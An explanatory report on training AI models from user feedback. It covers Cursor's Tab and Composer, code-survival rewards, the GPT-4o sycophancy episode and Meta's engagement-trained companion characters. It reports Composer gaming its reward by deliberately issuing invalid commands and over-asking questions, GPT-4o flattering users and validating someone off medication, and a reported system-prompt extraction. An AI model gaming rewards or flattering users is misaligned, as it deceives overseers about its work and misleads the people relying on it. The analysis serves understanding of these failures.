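Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that she wanted only yes or no. The model might have given the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.5 before the complaint, but only 0.05 with the complaint in its context. The signal for the comma is the log of the ratio of these probabilities, log 0.1 or about −2.3, so training makes the comma less likely. "YES" becomes more likely given the complaint, so it gets a positive signal. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

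The method also handles changes of subject well. If someone asks for an email and then asks for 27 × 4, the second message hardly affects how likely the model would be to write that email, so the exchange changes the model very little. A system that treated every follow-up as a complaint would wrongly learn that the email was bad.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected because they contained feedback. The gains were mostly modest. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open-weight model, improved on all five main tests, including a rise from 49.3 to 51.9 on a general test of answer quality. The 4-billion version rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on that test but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard maths and coding problems. When the team trained the 8-billion version on randomly chosen conversations, its maths and coding score fell slightly,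 from 14.0 to 13.4.

Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that this method cannot distinguish a fair complaint from a manipulative one. If a user tells the model to stop refusing and just answer, the model gives the refusal a lower probability after seeing that message, so training penalizes the refusal. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that the model uses when it reconsiders its answer. That might work, but the principles would come from the developer.

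The vegan pasta problem also remains, because a sincere complaint may apply to only one person. To separate general lessons from those that depend on the situation, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, propose asking whether an answer could have fully satisfied the original request without what the user now wants. A good answer to a factual question can't contain a factual error, so a correction should change what the model does for everyone. But a pasta recipe can be good without being vegan, so a request for a vegan version should affect only situations where it fits. A new, unrelated request provides no information about the old answer.

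Li and colleagues train two small add-ons to the same model. One learns general corrections. The other uses a request and a draft answer to determine whether an optional refinement would suit them. They report strong results on two collections of user feedback. But a language model sorts the feedback into general corrections and optional refinements, and if it makes a mistake, one user's preference could become the default for everyone.

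All of these methods assume that the user knows whether the answer was good. Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when that assumption fails in *Learning through Discernment*. Small models worked through 30 tasks a day for simulated users, and each night they trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In one set of runs, the judge was a separate model that read only the users' reactions. An early version of this judge mistook users politely giving up for success, as when a shopper thanks the assistant for trying and says she will look on her own. Three of the five runs with that version collapsed after the first night's training.

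A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs performed about as well as a model trained on the true outcomes. They then slowly got worse, and by day 60 they did no better than a model that judged its own work. The training examples were still accurate, but there were too few of them.

Kongsilp also ran a customer-service test in which the customer could see the conversation but not the company's database. Suppose the agent says it has cancelled an order and the customer thanks it, but the order is still active. The judge correctly read such customers as grateful, yet 80% of the attempts it passed on as lessons were failures. The test used very small models and simulated users, so the percentage may not carry over to real products. The underlying problem will carry over, because reactions can't reveal information the user never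 had, however accurately the judge reads them.

### Accepting a suggestion

Programmers can often see quickly whether a suggestion is what they wanted. Cursor, which makes a code editor of the same name, uses their acceptances and rejections to train Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab displays a suggestion if its confidence is high enough, and the programmer can press a key to accept it. Tab runs more than 400 million times a day, so Cursor gets a large amount of this data.

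Someone still has to decide how sure Tab should be before it interrupts. If Cursor rewarded acceptances and ignored rejections, Tab would do best by suggesting something at every keystroke. If it rewarded only a high rate of acceptance, Tab would do best by staying quiet unless it was almost certain. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the solution with a simple example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making the suggestion is

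0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive when p is above 0.25, so Tab should make the suggestion only if it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The average reward is better than silence at a 40% chance (0.15) and worse at 10% (−0.15).

More generally, if the reward for an accepted suggestion is a and the penalty for a rejected one is b, the threshold is b / (a + b). With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, it would be 10%, and Tab would interrupt far more often. Users' behaviour determines p, but Cursor chooses a and b, and so decides how many bad suggestions to tolerate for each good one. Its actual reward is more complicated and takes account of the suggestion's size. Without an adjustment like this, the reward for a closing bracket would be the same as for a whole function, and the bracket would be much more likely to be accepted.

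The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version and collects reactions to it every one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the suggestions that disappeared were ones they would have rejected, so the change seems to have hurt no one.

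Tab is close to an ideal case for learning from users. The person who judges the suggestion asked for help with that line, knows what she was about to type, and reacts within seconds. But she may delete the code a minute after accepting it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a measure that partly accounts for this, the number of characters that programmers both accept and keep. That number rose by 20% with a new model for GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, while the acceptance rate rose by 12%.

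### Composer's two reward hacks

Cursor has extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming jobs by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours, so the model can change several times a day. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of conversations with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for serious regressions, and releases the result.

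In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. If the gains are real, they are small, but frequent small gains could add up.

Composer also found two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. One involved the commands it writes to use tools, such as a program that reads a file. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid command, so Composer learned to write invalid commands on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

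Composer's other trick was to ask the user to clarify the request. Part of the reward came from its edits, so asking let it avoid the penalty for a bad one. Asking is often the right thing to do, but the reward never penalized Composer for asking too many questions, and the share of replies in which it edited any code began to fall. Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Both tricks exploit a scoring rule that works well for Tab, which earns zero when it shows nothing. That is fair for Tab because a programmer who gets no suggestion carries on typing. But Composer's user has asked for something, so she loses time when Composer breaks its own command or puts off the work by asking a question, and Composer's reward for this was still zero.

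Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reply that real users make cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated environment just gets a higher score, but people trying to finish their work will object, so each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report. The researchers add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must make the model better.

Assuming that condition holds ignores most of the problem. The broken commands may well have annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding exactly the examples that would have shown it. With the questions, Cursor caught the change through its own monitoring. At Meta, real users did not expose the premature goodbyes, and hearts kept increasing as the goodbyes became more common.

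The reply still has some merit. A programmer whose code won't run has every reason to say so, and her complaint gives Cursor's staff a lead to investigate that a simulation might not provide. But she has to notice the fault, her reaction has to be recorded in the data, and someone has to check whether the reward responds to it correctly. A five-hour cycle leaves staff little time for that check, and a fixed set of tests mostly catches failures someone has already thought of.

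### Whether kept code is correct code

Code that stays in a project seems to be stronger evidence than a keystroke accepting a suggestion, because bad code can take the programmer a weekend to fix. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method on this idea. When a programmer at Tencent Cloud pauses in the middle of a file, the software records the code before and after that point. When she moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, it records whatever code now fills the gap. Another model trims this to the piece she needed when she paused, and the completion model is trained to produce that piece.

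This gives the model a full answer to imitate, whereas Cursor's reward only scores how well it did. It also makes use of rejected suggestions, because the model trains on what the programmer wrote instead. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Dong and colleagues call the code that programmers leave behind "irrefutable ground truth" because people responsible for the outcome will correct the flaws. But a programmer may leave flaws in the code simply because the workday is over, and the acceptance rate can't show whether this happened, since it depends on the same people's judgement.

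In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that keeping code is different from checking it. They collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who used coding agents, AI systems that write and edit code over many steps, and had agreed to share that work. They compared collaborative sessions, where people and agents both wrote the code, with "vibe coding", where the agent wrote more than 99% of it. They then used a program called Semgrep to search the saved code for known kinds of security weakness.

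| | Share of agent's code that users kept | New security warnings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Vibe coding | 65.0% | 0.47 |

Code that people wrote entirely themselves had 0.12 security warnings per 1,000 lines. Users kept more of the agent's code in vibe-coding sessions, so a model rewarded for kept code would score better there, even though new code in those sessions drew about three times as many warnings as in collaborative ones. Baumann and colleagues caution that users may keep more because the agent's work suits them better, or because they check it less. The projects may also differ, and a warning does not prove that a weakness can be exploited. Still, a security hole often has no visible effect until somebody exploits it, so developers have little reason to remove it.

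Waiting longer before counting code as kept would help with some faults, but it would also count against code that was changed for other reasons. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed nearly 650,000 lines of code in 215 open-source projects to see when somebody first changed or deleted them. Programmers did not change AI agents' code sooner than human code. When they did change it, only 35.6% of the changes were bug fixes, compared with 32.5% for human code. Most of the other changes added features, improved the code or adapted it to something new. For example, a shop that stops selling gift cards can delete the code for them even if it worked.

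A file's size and recent history were also better predictors than the code itself of whether programmers would change an agent's code. A reward for long survival would therefore depend partly on where the code was. An agent could raise its score by putting new code in files that programmers rarely change, whether or not it belonged there.

None of this shows that agents' code is generally bad. In *Will It Survive?*, code from supervised assistants such as Copilot lasted longer than human code when every contribution counted equally, but the difference was not significant when every line counted equally. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) also finds that the result depends on how the code is counted, and that the data do not show that agents' code needs more bug fixes.

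If a programmer keeps the code a model wrote, that is decent evidence that she found it useful, and better evidence if she had read it. An AI developer doesn't have to rely on her reaction to catch problems she is likely to miss if software can check for them. For example, Cursor could run a security scanner on Composer's edits and reduce the reward for every new warning, even when the user was happy with the result.

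## What user feedback did to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. OpenAI trained it on users' choices, released a flattering update because users seemed to like it, and restored the model after users protested its removal. It later cited low usage as a reason to retire the model. OpenAI has explained some of these decisions publicly, and its employees have described others to reporters, so the model's history is the fullest record of how user feedback can affect a widely used model.

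### Choosing between two answers

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same request and asks which is better. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that relying on users' feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. According to the full article, reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), ChatGPT showed these pairs millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned the choices into a training signal. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

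One person involved described a reward model trained to copy users' choices. This is InstructGPT's method with users in place of paid labellers, except that nobody has told the users to check the facts before choosing.

Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals did little better on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning. OpenAI then put an anonymous version on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. It did far better than staff had expected. Training on user signals also raised the number of people using ChatGPT each day, an increase that one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump.

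GPT-4o's success on LM Arena showed that it appealed to people beyond those whose choices had trained it. But LM Arena's visitors made the same kind of judgement, so the result couldn't show whether the answers were more accurate. The training could still have been useful despite the flat science scores. People can choose sensibly between two drafts of a tactful email to a former boss, for example, and a physics test doesn't measure how well a model writes one.

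Some employees warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates because GPT-4o was so popular, the Journal reports. Its sources are anonymous, and it gives no weights, test scores or comparison with a version trained without users' choices. Based on this account, LUPO probably contributed to GPT-4o's appeal, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

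### The April 2025 update

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that by April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team running ChatGPT. Engineers built many candidate updates to GPT-4o, kept a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and compared those in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it each day.

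HH combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and feedback. In its longer account of the episode, OpenAI says one change was an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part" in the sycophancy once they were combined. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

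Other accounts are less cautious. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff traced the problem to too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI could test this explanation by training the same update without the thumbs reward, but it has not published such a comparison.

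The hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted them, and that they included a direction to match the user's "vibe". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Matching the mood of a user who is furious with her sister could easily mean taking the user's side, whatever the model had learned from ratings. OpenAI changed the instructions on the Sunday night after the release but withdrew the model the next day, so its staff evidently didn't think the instructions were the whole problem.

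OpenAI had several chances to catch the sycophancy before release. The model's results on maths, coding and general behaviour looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, even though its own model specification discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while sycophancy also affects ordinary users, such as someone who asks for an honest opinion of a business plan.

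The tests had missed the problem, but the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought it felt off. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Employees told the *Times* that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a fairly specific warning when it decided to release HH. It went ahead because users in the A/B test had reacted positively, and later called this "the wrong call".

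The A/B test was a weak check on the thumbs reward because both relied on users' approval. The Model Behavior team's unease came from a different kind of judgement, so it deserved more weight than its lack of numbers suggested.

The update reached all users on 25 April, and complaints began immediately. One user sarcastically proposed a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law describes a more alarming report, in which someone claimed they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April and finished about 24 hours later.

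Users in the A/B test liked a model that the public mocked within days. The loudest complainers were probably unlike the average user, but they had also seen other people's conversations. A woman who hears that her business idea is brilliant may reasonably be pleased. Once she sees that soggy cereal got similar praise, she knows the praise was worthless. A rating of one answer can't capture this, because the fault is giving everyone the same praise. If this is right, an A/B test with many more users might still have favoured HH.

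ChatGPT was still somewhat sycophantic after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, its version from late March. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman had said were too sycophantic, but going back to an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. It reported that the trouble lasted through the spring and summer, whereas HH, the flawed update that OpenAI withdrew, was in general use for only a few days. These cases can't show how common such crises were or whether another chatbot would have prevented them. OpenAI and others say it is unclear how much AI caused the crises and whether those affected would have become ill anyway. But if GPT-4o did contribute, HH was only a small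 part of the problem.

### The protest over GPT-5

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and described the new model as "less effusively agreeable". Willison (2025) noted that the older models disappeared from a consumer's account as soon as it got GPT-5, with no notice period. The next day, Altman announced on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support it. By 12 August, all paying users could choose it again. Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

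Some of the anger was about GPT-5's performance. Willison (2025) quotes Altman's admission that the software for switching between GPT-5's models had broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that developers complained of degraded performance. Other users were upset for more personal reasons. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

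*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and some did both. One user had a companion called Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Another used the model to help run a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow.

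Lai also found that being denied a choice was a separate grievance. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than others to use the language of rights (27.7% versus 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief. OpenAI might therefore have avoided some of the protest by leaving GPT-4o in the menu, even if GPT-5 had been just as cool in tone.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they say little about ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of other users. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, gathered a much larger set, 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 22,879 gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to its treatment:

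| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a history of working together | 11.4% |

A post could count towards two reasons. Wu used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts, so small differences between the rows mean little. The sample includes only people who used a campaign's hashtag, so it is a good guide to what the campaigners wanted but not to how many users agreed with them.

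### The code red memo

In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A month later, Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena. Altman responded with an internal memo declaring a "code red". He wanted staff to improve ChatGPT and delay other projects. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) dates the memo to 1 December.

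The memo called for "better use of user signals". Altman's example, according to the Journal, was that OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM arena". Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, takes this to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if that meant more sycophancy.

The quoted words make a weaker claim than that. They could cover staff reading complaints and fixing the problems, as well as training on users' choices, and they leave open how much weight the signals should get. But LM Arena is a worrying example to choose, because a model can rise there by being more appealing without being more accurate, and GPT-4o had already shown how effective that could be.

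The Journal reports that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of using such feedback. The company said it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not become too powerful, and a spokeswoman said it balanced that feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. This is a sensible response to April's mistake. But OpenAI has not published how much weight each signal now gets, so outsiders can't check whether a frank answer would now score higher than a flattering one.

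### Retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said users who missed the model had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that these models had better personalities, more support for creative work and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It also said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That 0.1% is easy to misread. Fortune (2026) calculated that it was about 100,000 people, assuming that 100 million people used ChatGPT daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put daily users in the hundreds of millions, which would mean several hundred thousand people. Most ChatGPT users also couldn't choose GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for those who paid. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

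Wu notes that in September 2025, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI had good safety reasons for this, but it made GPT-4o less dependable for the people most attached to it. Altman had said that usage would help decide the model's future, but OpenAI had affected that usage through its decisions about the default, the price and the switching. The 0.1% figure shows that few people still used GPT-4o under those conditions, but not how many would have chosen it if both models had been equally easy to get.

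According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in custom chatbots they had built. Developers lost the regularly updated version on 17 February. Wu reports that the newest fixed version still available dates from November 2024, before the updates of spring 2025. This makes it hard for outside researchers to study the version people were campaigning to save.

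### Did the training create the attachment?

OpenAI's supporters can argue that users wanted a warmer, more imaginative assistant and that the company was right to listen. Critics can reply that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on what users liked until some of them couldn't bear to lose it. If the critics are right, those users' protest is weak evidence of what they needed, because the model had helped to create the preference behind it.

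The practical complaints support OpenAI's decision to listen to users. A novelist who finds GPT-5 duller at brainstorming can compare the pages it helps her write with her earlier ones. She may be mistaken, but her complaint doesn't depend on any bond with the model. It is also reasonable to want warmth from a model that answers questions about bereavement.

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the common complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm, five times each, and had an AI judge score all 2,100 replies out of 10:

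| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in how the models handled risk for a loss of empathy. In a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for noticing the crisis in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

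These results don't show that the protesters imagined the change. The empathy scores are all so close to the maximum that the judge may have had little room to separate the models, and the scoring software is Keeman and Keeman's own product. They tested GPT-5-mini rather than the full GPT-5, and a developers' version of GPT-4o that may have differed from the one in ChatGPT. A ten-message script also can't reproduce the rapport a user builds with a model over a year. The results are better evidence that a model can sound sympathetic and still notice danger, and so that OpenAI did not have to accept GPT-4o's missed crises to offer warmth.

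The critics' case rests mainly on how OpenAI built the model. The company rewarded answers that users picked, and in April it released the candidate version that users returned to most often. This process would tend to produce a chatbot that people find hard to give up. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That fits the critics' account, but lonely people may simply use chatbots more. Some OpenAI employees also thought the study was too small and poorly designed, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

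People can become attached to chatbots without LUPO, as Replika's grieving users showed in 2023. Even if the training caused the attachment to GPT-4o, the preference would still have some value. Someone who comes to love opera because her aunt kept taking her really does love it. The critics also need to show that the attachment made users worse off, or that users would not want it if they understood how it arose.

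An experiment could test much of this. OpenAI could train two versions of a model that differ only in whether user feedback counts as a reward, and randomly assign consenting new users to one or the other for several months. If both groups became equally attached, the feedback could hardly be to blame. If the feedback group became more attached, researchers would then have to compare the two groups' friendships, sleep and work. Greater attachment with no benefit, or with harm, would favour the critics. If those users were doing better and still endorsed the relationship after a break from it, OpenAI's supporters would have the stronger case, even though training had created the preference. (Experiments on sycophancy have measured some of the short-term effects.)

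A blind comparison would help explain the protest. Campaigners could talk to GPT-4o and to a newer model on its warmest setting, each with access to the same past conversations, without knowing which was which. If they couldn't tell the two apart, they were probably objecting to losing the choice, or to the idea that their companion had gone. Researchers could also ask former users, some months after the withdrawal, whether they still wanted GPT-4o back. Wu found that posting declined gradually after February, but people may stop posting because they feel better or because they have given up.

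OpenAI already holds some of the relevant data. After GPT-5's release, it estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, but it has not given separate figures for GPT-4o and GPT-5 users. More evidence may come from a legal inquiry. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general demanded records from OpenAI in June 2026, including records on sycophancy and user retention.

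OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o in August 2025 was reasonable whichever side is right. People had built work and daily routines around the model and lost it without warning, and even someone with an unhealthy attachment may be better off with time to adjust. These reasons support a transition period, but not training the next model to inspire the same devotion. Letting users choose a warmer tone is safer than making the chatbot warmer for everyone, though some of the people most at risk from the warmest setting may choose it.

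## Engagement as a training goal

When OpenAI chose an update for GPT-4o in April 2025, engagement was one of several things it considered. Other companies have made it the main goal. High engagement doesn't guarantee that people approve of a product, and neither engagement nor approval guarantees that the product leaves them better off.

The reply that helps a user most can differ from the one he approves of most and from the one that keeps him engaged longest. Suppose a man who is two months behind with his rent tells a chatbot that he can't sleep. One reply tells him that his council has a hardship fund, that applications close on Friday, and which documents he needs. He finds it brusque and closes the app, but he gets the money. A second reply assures him that none of this is his fault and wishes him good night. He likes this reply best and gives it a heart, but he misses the deadline.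 A third suggests that he brought the trouble on himself, and he stays in the app arguing with it until two in the morning.

### Meta's companion characters

The most detailed public account of training for engagement comes from Meta. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta started from its Llama 3.1 model, tested seven versions before the public launch in July 2024, and released eight more by April 2025. The team's stated goal was to raise two numbers:

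breadth = the share of periods in which a person used the characters, averaged over everyone in the group

depth = the group's total engagement / the number of people who engaged at all

Nie and colleagues' definitions of breadth and depth don't specify whether a period is a day or whether depth counts messages, minutes or something else. If we use days and messages, a one-week test with four people might have one person who talks to a character on six days and sends 90 messages, one who sends 10 messages on a single day, and two who never open the app. Breadth would be (6/7 + 1/7 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25, and depth would be 100/2 = 50.

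If a new version leads the heavy user to send 190 messages over the same six days, depth doubles to 100 and breadth doesn't change. If the new version instead drives away the occasional user, depth rises to 90 even though the group sends fewer messages, because he no longer counts in the average. Breadth falls to about 0.21, which is a good reason to look at both measures. Both numbers would be the same whether the heavy user was writing a comic novel with her character or had stopped seeing her friends.

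Engagement depends on what people do over a week, so training software can't calculate it for a single reply. Meta used human judgments as a substitute. After each release, staff collected conversations from users and internal testers, filtered out private and unsafe material, removed near-duplicates, and limited any one character to 3% of the sample. Trained annotators compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote bad replies. Meta trained a reward model on the annotators' choices. Several models then wrote candidate replies to users' messages, and Meta trained the main model to imitate the highest-scoring ones, then used reinforcement learning to raise its scores further. Meta then compared the new version with the old one in a seven-day A/B test, usually giving each 10% of traffic.

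Annotators therefore supplied most of the reward, while users' behaviour told Meta whether a new version had worked. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch raised both breadth and depth, though not every gain was statistically significant. The results for three of them show the range:

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
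| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Users probably welcomed some of the changes. In their conversations, needless refusals fell from over 20% of replies to under 5%. In tests with internal users, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Other changes are harder to judge. Meta let characters send unrequested pictures, and breadth rose by 2.1% in the version that introduced this alongside other improvements. The training also made the model worse at maths. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a hard maths test, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from, though people chatting with characters may not mind.

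### Version 12

Version 12 failed because the reward model, which stood in for engagement, no longer predicted it. On users' conversations, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50–65%. On internal testers' conversations, the figure was only 43.7%, and when real users tried the new version, depth fell. Version 12 also used far more emojis.

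Nie and colleagues conclude that training pushed the model towards kinds of replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two figures, as a warning, and they aim for about 60%. This threshold is based largely on one failure, but the next three versions stayed within it and engagement rose again.

The rule protects Meta from a reward model that is wrong about engagement, but it doesn't protect users from a version that raises engagement by, for example, making them more dependent on it. Version 12 counted as a failure because its users engaged with it less. If depth had risen by 18% because some lonely users had stopped going out, Meta's tests would have recorded a success.

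### Why Meta didn't reward users' reactions directly

Meta also trained models to predict five things users do: reply within ten minutes, send a heart, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down, or write feedback. In a small study, predicted replies and thumbs-up mostly agreed with the annotators' preferences about which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that made these signals unsafe as a reward for reinforcement learning:

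- Users often skip the thumbs-up when a character asks a clarifying question and give it to the eventual answer. A model rewarded for thumbs-up would learn to write long answers and stop asking. (Cursor's Composer, under a different reward, learned to ask too much.)
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up as a conversation ends, which favours flattery and farewells, as with Meta's heart reactions.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. The reward model can therefore predict a reaction by recognising the activity, without judging the reply.
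- A user who is already in a good mood may reward a poor reply because of the good ones before it.

Meta therefore used predictions of whether users would reply or give a thumbs-up only as extra scores when ranking candidate responses for the model to imitate. Flaws in the signal matter much less this way, because ranking can only choose among a handful of responses that existing models already write, whereas reinforcement learning keeps moving the model towards whatever the signal overrates.

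The choice of practice material also introduced a bias. Staff first looked for difficult conversations by picking those with low average scores. Long conversations tend to score lower whatever their quality, so this over-represented role-play and romance by a factor of four. Staff then switched to conversations where the candidate replies differed most in score. Otherwise, the model would have practiced romance far more than users' requests called for.

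These precautions are sensible, and few companies have described their own so openly, but they only make the engagement measure more accurate. Meta's other tests covered safety, tone, formatting, refusals and general ability, but not whether users were glad of the time they had spent or felt less lonely. A one-week test would miss most lasting changes anyway. Nie and colleagues describe the conversations as centred on entertainment, social connection and well-being, and they cite a paper called "AI companions reduce loneliness". That may be true of Meta's users too, but breadth and depth could rise either way.

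### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies have long used engagement to decide what people see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether the resulting feeds match what users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like each one.

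The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the newest-first feed. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility to political opponents in the tweets | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
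| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Yet overall, participants liked the tweets it chose only slightly more than those in a chronological list, and they liked its political tweets less. The theory that feeds serve people's impulses at the expense of their reflective preferences predicts this kind of gap between time spent and satisfaction. Outside politics, however, the ranking did not reduce satisfaction and may have raised it slightly, which is a fair point in defense of engagement.

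Asking people what they want also had a drawback. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards opponents.

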